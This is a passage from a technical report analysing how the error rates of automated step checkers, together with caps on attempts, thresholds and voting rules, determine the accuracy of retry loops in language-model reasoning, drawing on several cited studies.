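| 2 | 87.8% | 27% | 91.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 91.3% | 40% | 92.2% | 44% |
| 5 | 92.3% | 45% | 92.3% | 45% |
| Unlimited | 92.3% | 45% | 92.3% | 45% |

If the loop falls back on an unchecked attempt when it reaches the cap, checking still helps exactly when e₋ + e₊ < 1, whatever the cap, because V_k always lies between μ and q. If reaching the cap counts as a failure instead, the condition is stricter. For example, with a cap of one attempt, the loop succeeds with probability μ(1 − e₋), which never exceeds μ, so checking cannot improve accuracy.

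*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports such a loss on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. A coding agent resolved 32.5% of the issues with one attempt, but 25.1% when a language model filtered the repairs and the system submitted nothing after a rejection. The filter discarded about 23% of the correct repairs, and the agent made no second attempt to replace them.

The cap also affects which error lowers accuracy more. Yu and colleagues conclude that a high e₋ is worse than a high e₊ when the budget is limited. In the example, this holds if the loop fails after two attempts. Adding ten percentage points to e₋ lowers V₂ from 87.8% to 83.2%, while adding ten to e₊ lowers it to 86.4%. But with four or more attempts, the increase in e₊ lowers accuracy more.

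The conclusion does not hold in general for the unchecked fallback that Yu and colleagues use, with one budget for the whole chain. If the budget allows M checked attempts and M is no larger than n, the accuracy is

μⁿ × [1 + (1 − μ)J]^M.

Here accuracy depends only on the sum of the two error rates, through J, so raising e₋ by one point lowers accuracy exactly as much as raising e₊ by one point. With ten steps and ten checked attempts, accuracy in the example is 33%, and adding ten points to either rate lowers it to 28%. The proof that raising either error rate alone lowers accuracy also holds for larger budgets, because having fewer steps left is never a disadvantage.

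Raising the cap on attempts makes the checker more likely to accept a wrong answer on problems that the generator cannot solve. If every proposal is wrong, the chance that at least one passes within k attempts is 1 − (1 − e₊)^k, which approaches 1 as k grows. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, criticise an earlier reliability bound for agents because it leaves out the number of retries, although false accepts accumulate over repeated attempts. Their own automated checks accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work, but accepted 23.3% of pieces damaged in a new way. At that rate, if each attempt contained a fresh defect of the new kind, at least one would pass within three attempts 55% of the time.

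### The ceiling on resampling whole answers

The formulas also apply when the "step" is a complete answer and n = 1, as in systems that generate programs until one passes a set of tests. In 2024, many people hoped that such resampling would let weak models match strong ones, given enough computing power.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argued in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false accepts set a ceiling on accuracy that more attempts cannot raise. In this report's notation, that ceiling is q. If a strong model's first-try accuracy is higher than a weak model's accuracy among answers that pass the tests, the weak model cannot catch up by retrying.

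They tested this on simple programming problems from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each benchmark's original tests as the checker and much more thorough tests to determine whether a program was actually correct. They drew at least 200 programs per model and problem on HumanEval, and 50 on MBPP. Several weaker models had a ceiling below GPT-4o's first-try accuracy. The models are now old, but the argument for the ceiling doesn't depend on them.

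Stroebl and colleagues mostly use "false positive rate" to mean the share of accepted programs that are wrong (1 − q), whereas e₊ is the share of wrong programs that are accepted. Their finding that weaker models produce false positives more often is therefore compatible with the rise in e₊ with generator strength described earlier. A strong model's wrong programs pass more often, but it writes far fewer of them, so a smaller share of its accepted programs is wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* presents the rise in e₊ as a replication of their work, although the two rates have different denominators.

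The odds form shows how a model with a higher e₊ can still have a higher ceiling. If the tests never reject a correct program, a weak model with μ = 10% and e₊ = 1.5% has a ceiling of 88%, while a strong model with μ = 87% and e₊ = 31% has a ceiling of 96%, although its e₊ is about twenty times as high.

### Why the best number of attempts can be small

Stroebl and colleagues also asked what limit on attempts is best when wrong answers do harm. They assigned a value of 1 to accepting a correct program, a fixed penalty to accepting a wrong one, and 0 to accepting none. Even with free computation, the best limit was often below 10 attempts. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was at most 5 for all four models in their main comparison. With a high enough penalty, it was zero, meaning the model was not worth using.

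A single problem with constant rates cannot produce this result. If a wrong answer costs L, the expected value of k attempts is

(1 − r^k) × [q − L(1 − q)].

The sign of the second factor doesn't depend on k, so either every additional attempt is worth making or none is. A small positive optimum arises when the problems are a mix of easy and hard, as in the earlier example, because most problems left after several rejections are hard.

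Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model based on Llama 3.1 8B. In the model, 58% of the problems are easy, with μ = 0.87, and 42% are hard, with μ = 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. The first attempt has a 56% chance of a correct accept and an 11% chance of a false accept. After two rejections, only about 3% of the remaining problems are easy. The third attempt therefore has a 15% chance of a correct accept and a 21% chance of a false accept. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the best policy is to stop after two attempts.

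The best cap rises again if wrong answers carry no penalty, because V_k with failure at the cap never falls as k increases. A wrong answer scores the same as no answer in end-to-end accuracy, so maximising it always favours another attempt. Someone who prefers no answer to a wrong one should include an explicit penalty for wrong answers when choosing the cap.

### The exact formula for sampling and selecting

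*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* studied a slightly different procedure. The system generates N answers at once, checks them all, and submits one of the accepted answers at random. If the checker accepts none, the system fails. Writing s = a + c for the chance that an answer is accepted, the paper proves that the probability of submitting a correct answer is

S_N = (a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N].

This equals V_N for a retry loop that fails at the cap. The proof assigns each answer a random arrival time between 0 and 1, so choosing an accepted answer at random is the same as choosing the accepted answer that arrived first. An answer arriving at time u is correct and chosen with probability a(1 − su)^(N−1), because no other accepted answer can have arrived earlier. Summing over all N answers and integrating over arrival times gives the formula.

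The first accepted answer is as likely to be correct as any later one, so checking answers one at a time and stopping at the first acceptance does not reduce accuracy. In simulations based on competition programming problems, stopping early matched the success rate of the fixed plan while using 5–25% fewer resources.

By the formula, success after N attempts falls short of its ceiling by a fraction (1 − s)^N of that ceiling, and s is at least the lower of 1 − e₋ and e₊. With e₊ = 30% and e₋ below 30%, ten attempts therefore reach at least 97% of the ceiling on any problem. With e₊ = 2%, ten attempts may reach less than half the ceiling on a hard problem, but the ceiling is much higher. For small N, success is within N(1 − μ)e₊ of what a checker with no false accepts would achieve, so the ceiling has a noticeable effect only as the number of attempts grows.

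For a collection of problems, the formula has to be applied to each problem and the results averaged, for the reasons given earlier about pooled rates. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* did this with estimates from 32 labelled answers per problem and predicted success for up to 8,192 answers. With a simulated checker, the average error was 1.9 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for a power-law curve fitted to the same data. The simulation was built to satisfy the independence assumption, so this result mainly tests the estimates of difficulty.

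Real checkers are a harder test of the predictions. When the checker was the public tests of the competition problems, the average prediction error was 2.1 points, compared with 2.8 for the power law. When the checker was a language model judging software repairs, the average error was 2.7 points, compared with 6.7 for the power law, although those predictions extended only to 16 attempts.

The gap between finding a correct answer and selecting it can be very large. With enough attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 98% of the 128 mathematics problems mentioned earlier. Majority voting, which chooses the most common answer and needs no separate checker, stayed near 43% accuracy however many answers the model sampled. Majority voting doesn't follow the accept-or-reject formula, but in both cases more samples do not help if the selection rule keeps choosing the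 same wrong answer.

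## Choosing between a lenient and a strict checker

A checker that misjudges more steps can still make a retry loop more accurate. At μ = 0.8, the lenient checker from the earlier sections (e₋ = 5%, e₊ = 20%) misjudges 8% of steps, and the strict checker (e₋ = 50%, e₊ = 5%) misjudges 41%. But under the accuracy formula with unlimited retries, a ten-step chain ends correctly about 60% of the time with the lenient checker and 78% with the strict one.

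### How the checker with more mistakes wins

The table follows 1,000 proposed steps, 800 of them correct, through each checker.

| | Lenient checker | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps accepted | 760 | 400 |
| Correct steps rejected | 40 | 400 |
| Wrong steps accepted | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong steps rejected | 160 | 190 |
| Overall error rate | 8% | 41% |
| Youden's index, J | 0.75 | 0.45 |
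| Likelihood ratio, Λ | 4.75 | 10 |
| Accuracy per accepted step | 95.0% | 97.6% |
| Accuracy over ten steps | 60% | 78% |
| Expected attempts for ten steps | 12.5 | 24.4 |

The strict checker makes 410 mistakes, but 400 are false rejects, which the loop recovers from by trying again. Only the 10 false accepts cause lasting errors, and they make up 2.4% of the steps the checker accepts. The lenient checker makes 80 mistakes, but 40 are false accepts, which make up 5% of the steps it accepts.

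A checker that accepts everything would misjudge only the 200 wrong steps, for an overall error rate of 20%. That is half the strict checker's error rate, but ten-step accuracy would stay at 11%, the same as with no checker.

With unlimited retries, reasoning succeeds more often with the strict checker at any chain length n and any step accuracy μ between 0 and 1, because the strict checker has a higher Λ, which does not depend on n or μ. Its relative advantage grows with chain length. Over 100 steps, the success rate is 8.5% with the strict checker and 0.6% with the lenient one. The strict checker also has a lower overall error rate when μ is below 0.25, where most proposals are wrong.

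The strict checker requires about twice as many attempts per finished chain. If runs that have gone wrong take as long as the others, 1,000 attempts produce 80 finished chains with the lenient checker (48 correct and 32 wrong) and 41 with the strict one (32 correct and 9 wrong). Someone with many problems and an easy way to discard wrong answers might therefore prefer the lenient checker even without a cap, while someone who needs an answer to each problem and will rely on it would prefer the strict one.

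Real checkers can differ as much as these two. Of the two checkers quoted earlier from *Checking the Checkers*, the language model has a Λ of about 2.5 and AceMath-7B-RM about 30. If their error rates applied to steps at μ = 0.8, AceMath would make more mistakes overall (32% against 20%) but give 92% accuracy over ten steps instead of 38%. This comparison probably overstates AceMath's advantage, because the wrong solutions it was tested on were made by deliberately corrupting correct ones, and such errors may be easier to spot than a generator's natural errors.

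### How a cap on attempts reverses the order

If the loop can make only 15 attempts in total and an unfinished chain counts as a failure, the loop succeeds about 56% of the time with the lenient checker and about 3% with the strict one.

To calculate this, let s be the chance that the checker accepts an attempt, which is 0.80 for the lenient checker and 0.41 for the strict one. A chain of n steps succeeds if its first n accepted steps are all correct and the checker accepts n steps within the M attempts allowed. How long an acceptance takes is independent of whether the accepted step is correct, so the two probabilities multiply:

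accuracy = qⁿ × P(at least n acceptances in M attempts),

where q is the accuracy per accepted step and the number of acceptances follows a binomial distribution with M trials and success probability s. With 15 attempts, the lenient checker accepts ten steps 94% of the time, and 0.94 × 0.60 is about 56%. The strict checker accepts ten steps only 4% of the time, and 0.04 × 0.78 is about 3%.

| Total attempts allowed | Lenient checker | Strict checker |
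|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 0.01% |
| 12 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 56% | 3% |
| 20 | 60% | 21% |
| 25 | 60% | 48% |
| 27 | 60% | 57% |
| 28 | 60% | 61% |
| 40 | 60% | 77% |
| Unlimited | 60% | 78% |

The strict checker becomes more accurate than the lenient one at a budget of 28 attempts. A budget equal to the strict checker's average of 24.4 attempts is too small because many runs need more than that. To match the lenient checker, the strict one has to finish at least 77% of its chains (0.60/0.78), but it finishes only 62% with 25 attempts.

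In longer chains, the strict checker catches up with the lenient one at fewer attempts per step. Over 100 steps, its advantage in accuracy is so large that it needs to finish only 7% of its chains to match the lenient checker. It reaches that point at about 2.2 attempts per step, compared with 2.8 for the ten-step chain.

The comparison also depends on what happens when the attempts run out. If the process then completes the chain without checks, the lenient checker's lead at 15 attempts shrinks to 59% against 39%, and the strict checker is more accurate at 22 attempts. If each step has its own cap and reaching it counts as a failure, the strict checker needs a cap of seven attempts per step to be more accurate. This allows up to 70 attempts in all, although the average is still about 24. A shared cap can be lower in total because attempts left over from steps that pass at once can be used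 on other steps.

These calculations assume that the strict checker rejects each correct step with the same 50% probability. An average false-reject rate of 50% could also come from a checker that rejects everything on half of the problems. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested checking programs that language models wrote for agent tasks and found that 88–96% of each model's false rejections came from programs that rejected every test case on their task, right or wrong.

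Suppose the strict checker rejects every step on half of the problems. To have the same average error rates, it would need e₋ = 0 and e₊ = 10% on the other half. Λ is still 10 there, so accuracy would be 78% on those problems and zero on the rest. Overall accuracy would be 39%, below the lenient checker's 60%, and more retries would not raise it.

### Why the measures disagree

The conflict between the measures is easiest to see on a graph that shows each checker as a point, with e₊ on the horizontal axis and the share of correct steps it accepts, 1 − e₋, on the vertical axis. The strict checker is at (0.05, 0.50) and the lenient one is at (0.20, 0.95). A perfect checker would be in the top left corner.

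Each measure divides this square into lines along which all checkers score the same.

- Checkers with equal Λ lie on a straight line through the origin, whose slope is Λ. Steeper lines are better.
- Checkers with equal J lie on lines of slope 1. Higher lines are better.
- Checkers with equal overall error rates lie on lines of slope (1 − μ)/μ, which is 0.25 at μ = 0.8. Again, higher lines are better.

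Moving from the strict checker to the lenient one raises the acceptance rate by 0.45 for correct steps and by 0.15 for wrong ones, so the line between the two checkers has a slope of 3. Any measure whose lines of equal value are parallel and flatter than that ranks the lenient checker higher, as J and the overall error rate both do. A weighted error rate would rank the strict checker higher only if each false accept counted as more than 12 false rejects. The lines of equal Λ are steeper than 3 at both points, and Λ ranks the strict checker higher.

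Which lines to use depends on the budget. If a run has ten attempts for ten steps and fails when they run out, every attempt must produce a correct step that the checker accepts, so accuracy depends only on e₋ and the lines are horizontal. With ten attempts and an unchecked fallback, accuracy depends on J, as the previous section showed, and the lines have slope 1. With unlimited attempts, accuracy depends only on Λ. A larger budget therefore makes false accepts matter more relative to false rejects.

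Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, derive a formula that connects J with the accuracy of a retry loop. When nothing limits how far the accepted answers may differ from the generator's usual output, it can be rearranged as

q − μ = μ(1 − μ) × J/s.

The improvement in step accuracy is proportional to J divided by the acceptance rate s. For the lenient checker this is 0.16 × 0.75/0.80, or 15 percentage points. For the strict one it is 0.16 × 0.45/0.41, or 17.6 points. The strict checker gives the larger improvement because its J is 40% lower but its acceptance rate is 49% lower. Mukherjee and colleagues' conclusion that a smaller J means a larger shortfall from the best possible accuracy holds for two checkers with the same acceptance rate, but not for these two.

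### When one checker is better for every purpose

Statisticians have a stricter way to compare two tests that doesn't depend on a particular use. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) studied a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. An experiment produces an outcome whose probabilities depend on an unknown state of the world. Experiment A is more informative than experiment B if, in every decision problem, a person can achieve with A any losses they could achieve with B. For a step checker, the state is whether the step is correct, and the outcome is the verdict.

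One can compare two experiments without checking every possible decision problem, which would be impractical. If adding noise to one experiment's outcomes reproduces the other, the noisy version cannot be more useful than the original, because anyone who has the original can add the noise themselves. Blackwell proved that with two states the converse also holds, so whenever one experiment is more informative, adding some form of noise turns it into the other. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) adds that with two states the various ways of comparing experiments all agree and can be expressed through the two error rates.

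*Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) gives the condition in matrix form, with each experiment written as a table of probabilities that has one row per state and one column per outcome. Experiment P is more informative than Q exactly when PM = Q for some matrix M of noise probabilities. M must be the same for both states because whoever adds the noise does not know whether the step is correct.

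For a checker with two verdicts, M contains only two free numbers. Let α be the probability of keeping an acceptance, and β the probability of turning a rejection into an acceptance. To turn the lenient checker into the strict one, they would have to satisfy

0.95α + 0.05β = 0.50 (correct steps)

0.20α + 0.80β = 0.05 (wrong steps).

Turning the lenient checker into the strict one by adding noise would require α = 0.53 and β = −0.07, but a probability cannot be negative. Turning the strict checker into the lenient one would require α ≈ 1.78, and a probability cannot be above 1. Neither checker is a noisy version of the other, so neither is better for every purpose.

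Blackwell's test for experiments with two outcomes explains why. One checker is more informative than another only if its acceptances and its rejections are both at least as strong evidence as the other's. The strict checker's acceptances are stronger evidence that a step is correct (its Λ is 10, while the lenient checker's is 4.75). But the lenient checker's rejections are much stronger evidence that a step is wrong. It rejects wrong steps 16 times as often as correct ones (80% against 5%), while the strict checker rejects them only 1.9 times as often (95% against 50%). At μ = 0.8, 68% of the steps that the strict checker rejects are correct.

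A simple retry loop discards rejected steps, so with unlimited attempts it benefits only from reliable acceptances. A rewriting loop revises the rejected steps instead, and can gain more from the lenient checker. At the repair and damage rates of the earlier rewriting example, one round raises step accuracy by 7.2 percentage points with the lenient checker and 1.5 points with the strict one.

A more informative checker can give lower accuracy in a particular loop. A checker that accepts everything (α = β = 1) is less informative than the strict checker, because it is a noisy version of any other checker. But if a ten-step problem allows ten attempts in total and the run fails at the cap, accepting everything gives 11% accuracy and obeying the strict checker gives 0.01%. Blackwell's order guarantees only that the best use of the more informative checker is at least as good as the best use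 of the less informative one. Here, the best use of the strict checker is to ignore its verdicts and accept every step, which gives the same 11%.

### Why rejecting at random does not help

The strict checker is more accurate because it is selective, and rejecting more steps at random would not have the same effect. Suppose the lenient checker discards half of its acceptances at random. It then accepts 47.5% of correct steps and 10% of wrong ones. Both rates have halved, so Λ is still 4.75 and ten-step accuracy is still 60%, but the expected number of attempts doubles to 25. The lenient checker is now about as slow as the strict one and rejects slightly more correct steps, but is no more accurate than before. On the graph, random rejection moves a checker straight towards the origin, along a line of equal Λ.

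Accepting some of the strict checker's rejected steps at random is worse, because it lowers accuracy. To accept 80% of all steps, as the lenient checker does, the strict checker would have to accept about two thirds of the steps it now rejects. It would then accept 83% of correct steps and 68% of wrong ones, and ten-step accuracy would fall from 78% to 16%.

Asking a checker to be more cautious raises accuracy only if the extra rejections remove a larger share of the wrong steps it had been accepting than of the correct ones. If the shares are equal, the extra rejections only increase the number of attempts needed.

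### Moving the threshold of a single checker

Many checkers give each step a score and accept it if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers e₊ and raises e₋. The ROC curve ("receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection) shows every combination of e₊ and e₋ that can be reached by changing the threshold, on the same axes as the graph above. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the checker rejects everything, to the top right, where it accepts everything.

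The lenient and strict checkers could be two thresholds on the same score. The line from the origin to the strict checker has a slope of 10, the line from there to the lenient checker has a slope of 3, and the line from there to the top right corner has a slope of 0.0625. The curve is concave because its slope never increases from left to right.

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how the shape of this curve determines accuracy when a system retries whole answers to one question. The same results apply to a single step in a retry loop. The paper proves that a stricter threshold never lowers accuracy on a concave curve, and always raises it if the curve is strictly concave. This is because Λ is the slope of the line from the origin to the chosen point, and on a concave curve this line never gets flatter as the point moves left.

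If the curve is not concave, a stricter threshold can lower accuracy. This happens when some wrong answers get the highest scores, so that raising the threshold removes a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones. Such answers are a concern because *Checking the Checkers* reports that single symbols or generic opening phrases, submitted as answers, raised the average false-accept rate to 80.6% for a Llama-3-70B judge and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B. Whether this affects a retry loop depends on how often the generator writes such answers.

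Tightening the threshold also has diminishing returns. On the three-part curve above, moving from "accept everything" to the lenient checker adds 0.25 attempts per step and raises step accuracy from 80% to 95%. Moving from the lenient to the strict checker requires another 1.19 attempts per step and raises step accuracy by only 2.6 points. Over a ten-step chain, those 2.6 points still raise the chain's accuracy from 60% to 78%, so a stricter threshold is easier to justify for a long chain than for a single answer.

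### The limit of strictness

As the threshold rises towards the point where nothing passes, Λ approaches the slope of the ROC curve at the origin. Dorner and colleagues prove that this slope determines the highest accuracy that strictness can reach. If the slope at the origin is T′(0), the limit is

q = μT′(0) / [μT′(0) + 1 − μ].

For the three-part curve, T′(0) is 10. The strict checker already has this ratio, so raising its threshold further would have the same effect as random rejection, requiring more attempts without improving accuracy.

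The limit is 100% if the curve starts above the origin, because some threshold then accepts some correct steps and no wrong ones. The loop reaches this limit with a finite average number of attempts. For example, if 80% of proposed steps are correct and the threshold accepts 30% of those, each step takes an average of 1/(0.8 × 0.3), or about 4.2, attempts.

Measurements at low thresholds put only loose bounds on this limit. Suppose someone has measured a checker at the lenient threshold and at every threshold below it, and knows that its ROC curve is concave. In the worst case, the rest of the curve is a straight line from the lenient point to the origin, so Λ stays at 4.75 and ten-step accuracy never exceeds 60%. In the best case, the flat stretch through the lenient point continues left to the vertical axis, meeting it at 0.9375. A stricter threshold would then accept 94% of correct steps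 and no wrong ones, and accuracy would be 100%. The strict checker's 78% lies between these extremes, and all three cases fit the same measurements at low thresholds.

Dorner and colleagues prove this in general. If concavity is not assumed, any accuracies measured with little compute are compatible with an eventual accuracy of 0 or 100%. With concavity, accuracy cannot fall below its present level, but if it is still rising, it could either level off there or reach 100%. Trials with little compute therefore cannot show which of two checkers will be better with much more. Finding out requires measuring e₊ at the strict threshold itself.

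### Tests on GSM8K and MATH500

Dorner and colleagues tested the theory on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH500, a set of competition problems. Models from the Qwen3 and Llama families wrote the answers and scored them from 0 to 10 after reasoning about them. In most tests, the score was the average of five judgements, because a single judgement has few distinct values and so allows few thresholds.

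For a handful of GSM8K questions, they drew and scored 1,000 answers per question, estimated the ROC curve, and compared the predicted accuracy with simulated retries. The predictions were close, and on one question where the relative error became noticeable, the absolute error stayed below one percentage point. But the simulations reused the 1,000 answers from which the curves were estimated, so the close match is better evidence for the formula than for how well a small sample would predict new runs.

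To simulate compute budgets larger than the highest threshold required, the team had the checker reject some top-scoring answers at random. As expected, this used more compute without raising accuracy.

They also compare retrying with best-of-N selection, which draws a fixed number of answers and returns the one with the highest score. For a concave ROC curve, they prove that retrying is at least as accurate for the same average number of answers, and that both methods approach the same accuracy as that number grows. For example, suppose the scorer is perfect and each answer has an 80% chance of being correct (μ = 0.8). Best-of-2 always uses two answers and is right 96% of the time, since both answers are wrong in the other 4%. Retrying until the scorer accepts is always right and uses 1.25 answers on average, because it stops at the first correct answer.

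On the full test sets, Qwen3-1.7B wrote the answers, and the larger Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B checked them. Each problem got up to 25 attempts and counted as wrong if no answer was accepted. On both sets, retrying beat best-of-N at equal compute, but the gap closed as compute increased. On GSM8K, the two checkers gave the same accuracy at low compute but differed noticeably at higher compute, so a small trial would not have shown the difference.

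The theorems concern a single question, and a threshold that suits one question may not suit another. In the software-repair data from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a task's average score correlated at 0.59 with the share of attempts that solved it. A fixed threshold is therefore likely to be effectively stricter on hard tasks, where correct proposals are already rare, and this does more harm when attempts are capped.

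### Using two thresholds

A system can use two thresholds instead of one if it can sometimes call on a better but more expensive check, such as a human expert. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) considers a cheap score that is calibrated, meaning that 70% of the answers with a score of 0.7 are correct, and likewise for other scores. The goal is to minimise a weighted sum of false accepts, false rejects and expensive checks. An optimal rule accepts answers that score above the higher threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and uses the expensive check for those in between.

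Suppose the strict and lenient checkers are the two thresholds and the expensive check is perfect. At μ = 0.8, 39% of proposals fall between the thresholds; 36% of all proposals are correct ones in this range, and 3% are wrong ones. The expensive check accepts the correct ones and rejects the wrong ones, so the loop accepts 95% of correct steps overall, like the lenient checker, and 5% of wrong steps, like the strict checker. Ten-step accuracy rises to 88%, with about 13 attempts and five expensive checks. Applying the expensive check to every proposal would give 100% accuracy but take 12.5 expensive checks.

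### Verifier gain as a guide

Published comparisons of checkers often report accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, propose a measure that they call verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy.

For a single problem, the gain from unlimited retries is q − μ, where μ is the accuracy of the solver (the model that writes the answers) on one attempt and q is its accuracy with unlimited retries. The gain is 17.6 points for the strict checker and 15 for the lenient one, so it correctly ranks the strict checker higher, whereas checker accuracy ranks it lower (59% against 92%). A checker that accepts every answer has a gain of zero, yet its verdicts are right 90% of the time if the solver is right 90% of the time.

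Lu and colleagues studied 37 models from seven families on nine benchmarks, including mathematics, logic puzzles, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, and questions of general and scientific knowledge. To test the measure, they paired 12 models as solvers with the same 12 as checkers, for 144 combinations. The solver tried each problem up to ten times until the checker accepted an answer. If the checker accepted none, they kept the last attempt. The gain calculated from a single round of checking correlated with the actual improvement, and the correlation was considerably stronger with ten attempts than with three. This fits the theory, since the gain is defined for a loop with no limit on attempts.

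The two measures lead to different choices of checker. Models that solved the problems better were more accurate checkers. But they accepted more wrong answers when checking their own work or that of models from the same family, and they gained no more from checking themselves than weaker solvers did. The largest gains came from checking the answers of a different family. Across families, gains were smaller when the text of the solver's and checker's solutions was more similar. One explanation is that a model is more likely to accept the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

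Additional training in reasoning widened the difference in two generations of Qwen models. It made the models better solvers, but it lowered the gain from self-checking and raised the gain from checking other families. Lu and colleagues suggest that such models already check themselves as they work, leaving less for a separate check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. This comparison included only four families, so other differences between them could also explain the result.

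Gains were also larger for mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for questions that test knowledge. A filled-in Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to produce, whereas checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as stating it.

Verifier gain is a limited guide to choosing a step checker. Lu and colleagues calculate precision over a whole benchmark, so the earlier warning about pooled rates applies. In the example of 500 easy and 500 hard problems, verifier gain would be 41 points, but unlimited retries raised accuracy by only 26 points. The correlation Lu and colleagues found shows that verifier gain ranks pairs well, but not that it predicts the size of the improvement.

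The gain also depends on the solver, since it can never exceed 1 − μ. A checker that raises step accuracy from 94% to 99% has a gain of 5 points and a Λ of about 6, while one that raises it from 50% to 70% has a gain of 20 points and a Λ of 2.3. Λ is therefore the better measure for comparing checkers that were tested with different solvers, although the error rates themselves may change with the solver. Neither measure includes the number of attempts, so the strict checker scores higher on both even when a cap of 15 would make it fail on almost every problem.

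One way to account for the budget directly is to estimate each checker's error rates from a labelled sample, predict the accuracy it would give under the actual cap, and choose the checker with the highest prediction. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tested a planner that chooses generators, numbers of samples, numbers of checks and thresholds in this way. On new tasks, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best available option, while every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The predictions don't have to be exact, because an error that raises or lowers all of them equally leaves the ranking unchanged. The loss from a wrong choice is never larger than the difference between the prediction errors for the chosen option and the best one.

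## Combining several checks of the same step

A system can check each proposed step several times, by asking one model repeatedly or by asking several different checkers. It can then accept the step if all the checks accept it (unanimity), if most of them do (majority), or if at least one does (any-accept). Under each rule, the checks together act as a single checker with its own e₊ and e₋, so the accuracy formula for a retry loop still applies.

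### Three rules compared

Suppose half of the proposed steps are correct (μ = 0.5), and a single check has e₋ = 20% and e₊ = 40%. Suppose also that the checks are independent given correctness, meaning that once we know whether a step is correct, one check's verdict does not help predict another's. A correct step then passes all five checks with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, and a wrong step does so with probability 0.4⁵, or 1%. The binomial distribution gives the figures for the other rules.

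| Rule | Correct steps rejected | Wrong steps accepted | Average of the two | Λ | Accuracy per accepted step | Attempts per accepted step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 20% | 40% | 30% | 2.0 | 67% | 1.7 |
| Any of five | 0.03% | 92% | 46% | 1.1 | 52% | 1.04 |
| Majority of five | 6% | 32% | 19% | 3.0 | 75% | 1.6 |
| At least four of five | 26% | 9% | 17% | 8.5 | 89% | 2.4 |
| All five | 67% | 1% | 34% | 32 | 97% | 5.9 |

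Requiring unanimity gives the most accurate retry loop, even though its average error rate is higher than that of a single check and nearly twice that of a majority vote. Over ten steps, accuracy is 74% with unanimity, 5% with a majority vote and 2% with a single check. As with the strict checker, most of the mistakes under unanimity are false rejects, which the loop recovers from.

If a step is accepted only when every check accepts it, each independent check multiplies the odds that an accepted step is correct by the Λ of a single check, as Aksu proves. Here Λ doubles with each check and reaches 2⁵ = 32 with five. Majority voting lowers both error rates but raises Λ only from 2 to 3. Accepting a step when any check accepts it always gives a lower Λ than a single check, provided the check is informative (J > 0), and with many checks this rule accepts nearly everything.

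Each rule accepts a step when the number of accepting verdicts reaches a threshold. In the example, each extra acceptance multiplies the odds that the step is correct by six, so a stricter threshold always makes the loop more accurate.

A majority vote can match unanimity by using more checks, but it needs about 85 per attempt to reach 97%. It also requires that a wrong step be more likely to fail a check than to pass it, which unanimity does not. If e₊ were 60% instead of 40%, one check would give 57% accuracy, and requiring all five checks to pass would give 81%. A majority vote over very many checks would accept almost every step, right or wrong, so accuracy would return to 50%.

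### What unanimity costs

Requiring a step to pass all five checks takes 5.9 attempts per accepted step, compared with 1.6 when it only has to pass a majority. If every attempt receives all five checks, the unanimous rule uses about 30 checks per accepted step, and the majority rule uses 8.

Much of this checking is unnecessary, because a single rejection settles a unanimous vote. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* shows that stopping at the first rejection leaves accuracy and the number of attempts unchanged. In the example, it halves the number of checks to about 15 per accepted step. A majority vote can also stop early, once three verdicts agree, and then needs about 6 checks per accepted step. With early stopping, a unanimous vote averages at most 3.3 checks per attempt, however many it requires for acceptance. Stopping early does not reduce the number of extra proposals, which often take more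 compute than the checks.

Longer chains need more checks per step and more attempts. For a ten-step chain to be at least 90% accurate in the example, each step needs seven unanimous checks and an average of 9.5 attempts. For a hundred steps, it needs ten checks and 18.6 attempts. According to *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, the number of checks grows with the logarithm of n/δ, where n is the length of the chain and δ the permitted chance of failure. The number of attempts per step grows roughly as (n/δ) to the power

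ln[1/(1 − e₋)] / ln Λ,

which is 0.32 here. The exponent is zero for checks that never reject a correct step, so their false rejects add no attempts however long the chain is.

A cap on attempts can again reverse which rule is more accurate. If a step fails when it reaches the cap, requiring all five checks to pass is more accurate than requiring a majority of them only when the cap is at least eight attempts.

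Combining checks can also change the earlier choice between the lenient checker (e₋ = 5%, e₊ = 20%) and the strict one (e₋ = 50%, e₊ = 5%). Requiring two independent lenient checks to both accept a step gives e₋ = 9.75% and e₊ = 4%, which are both lower than the strict checker's rates. At μ = 0.8, the pair reaches 90% accuracy over ten steps with 13.7 attempts, while the strict checker reaches 78% with 24.4. With early stopping, which skips the second check if the first rejects the step, the pair makes about 25 checks, roughly as many as the strict checker.

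Any-accept is useful in the opposite situation, where false accepts are rare and attempts are limited. With 15 attempts for ten steps, the chain succeeded only 3% of the time with the strict checker. If each step passes when any of four independent strict checks accepts it, e₋ falls to 6% and e₊ rises to 19%. The chain then succeeds 57% of the time, about as often as with the lenient checker.

### Relays in series and in parallel

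Engineers met the same trade-off in the 1950s, when they tried to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, studied relays, which are switches operated by an electric current. Each relay has some probability of staying open when it should close, and some probability of being closed when it should be open.

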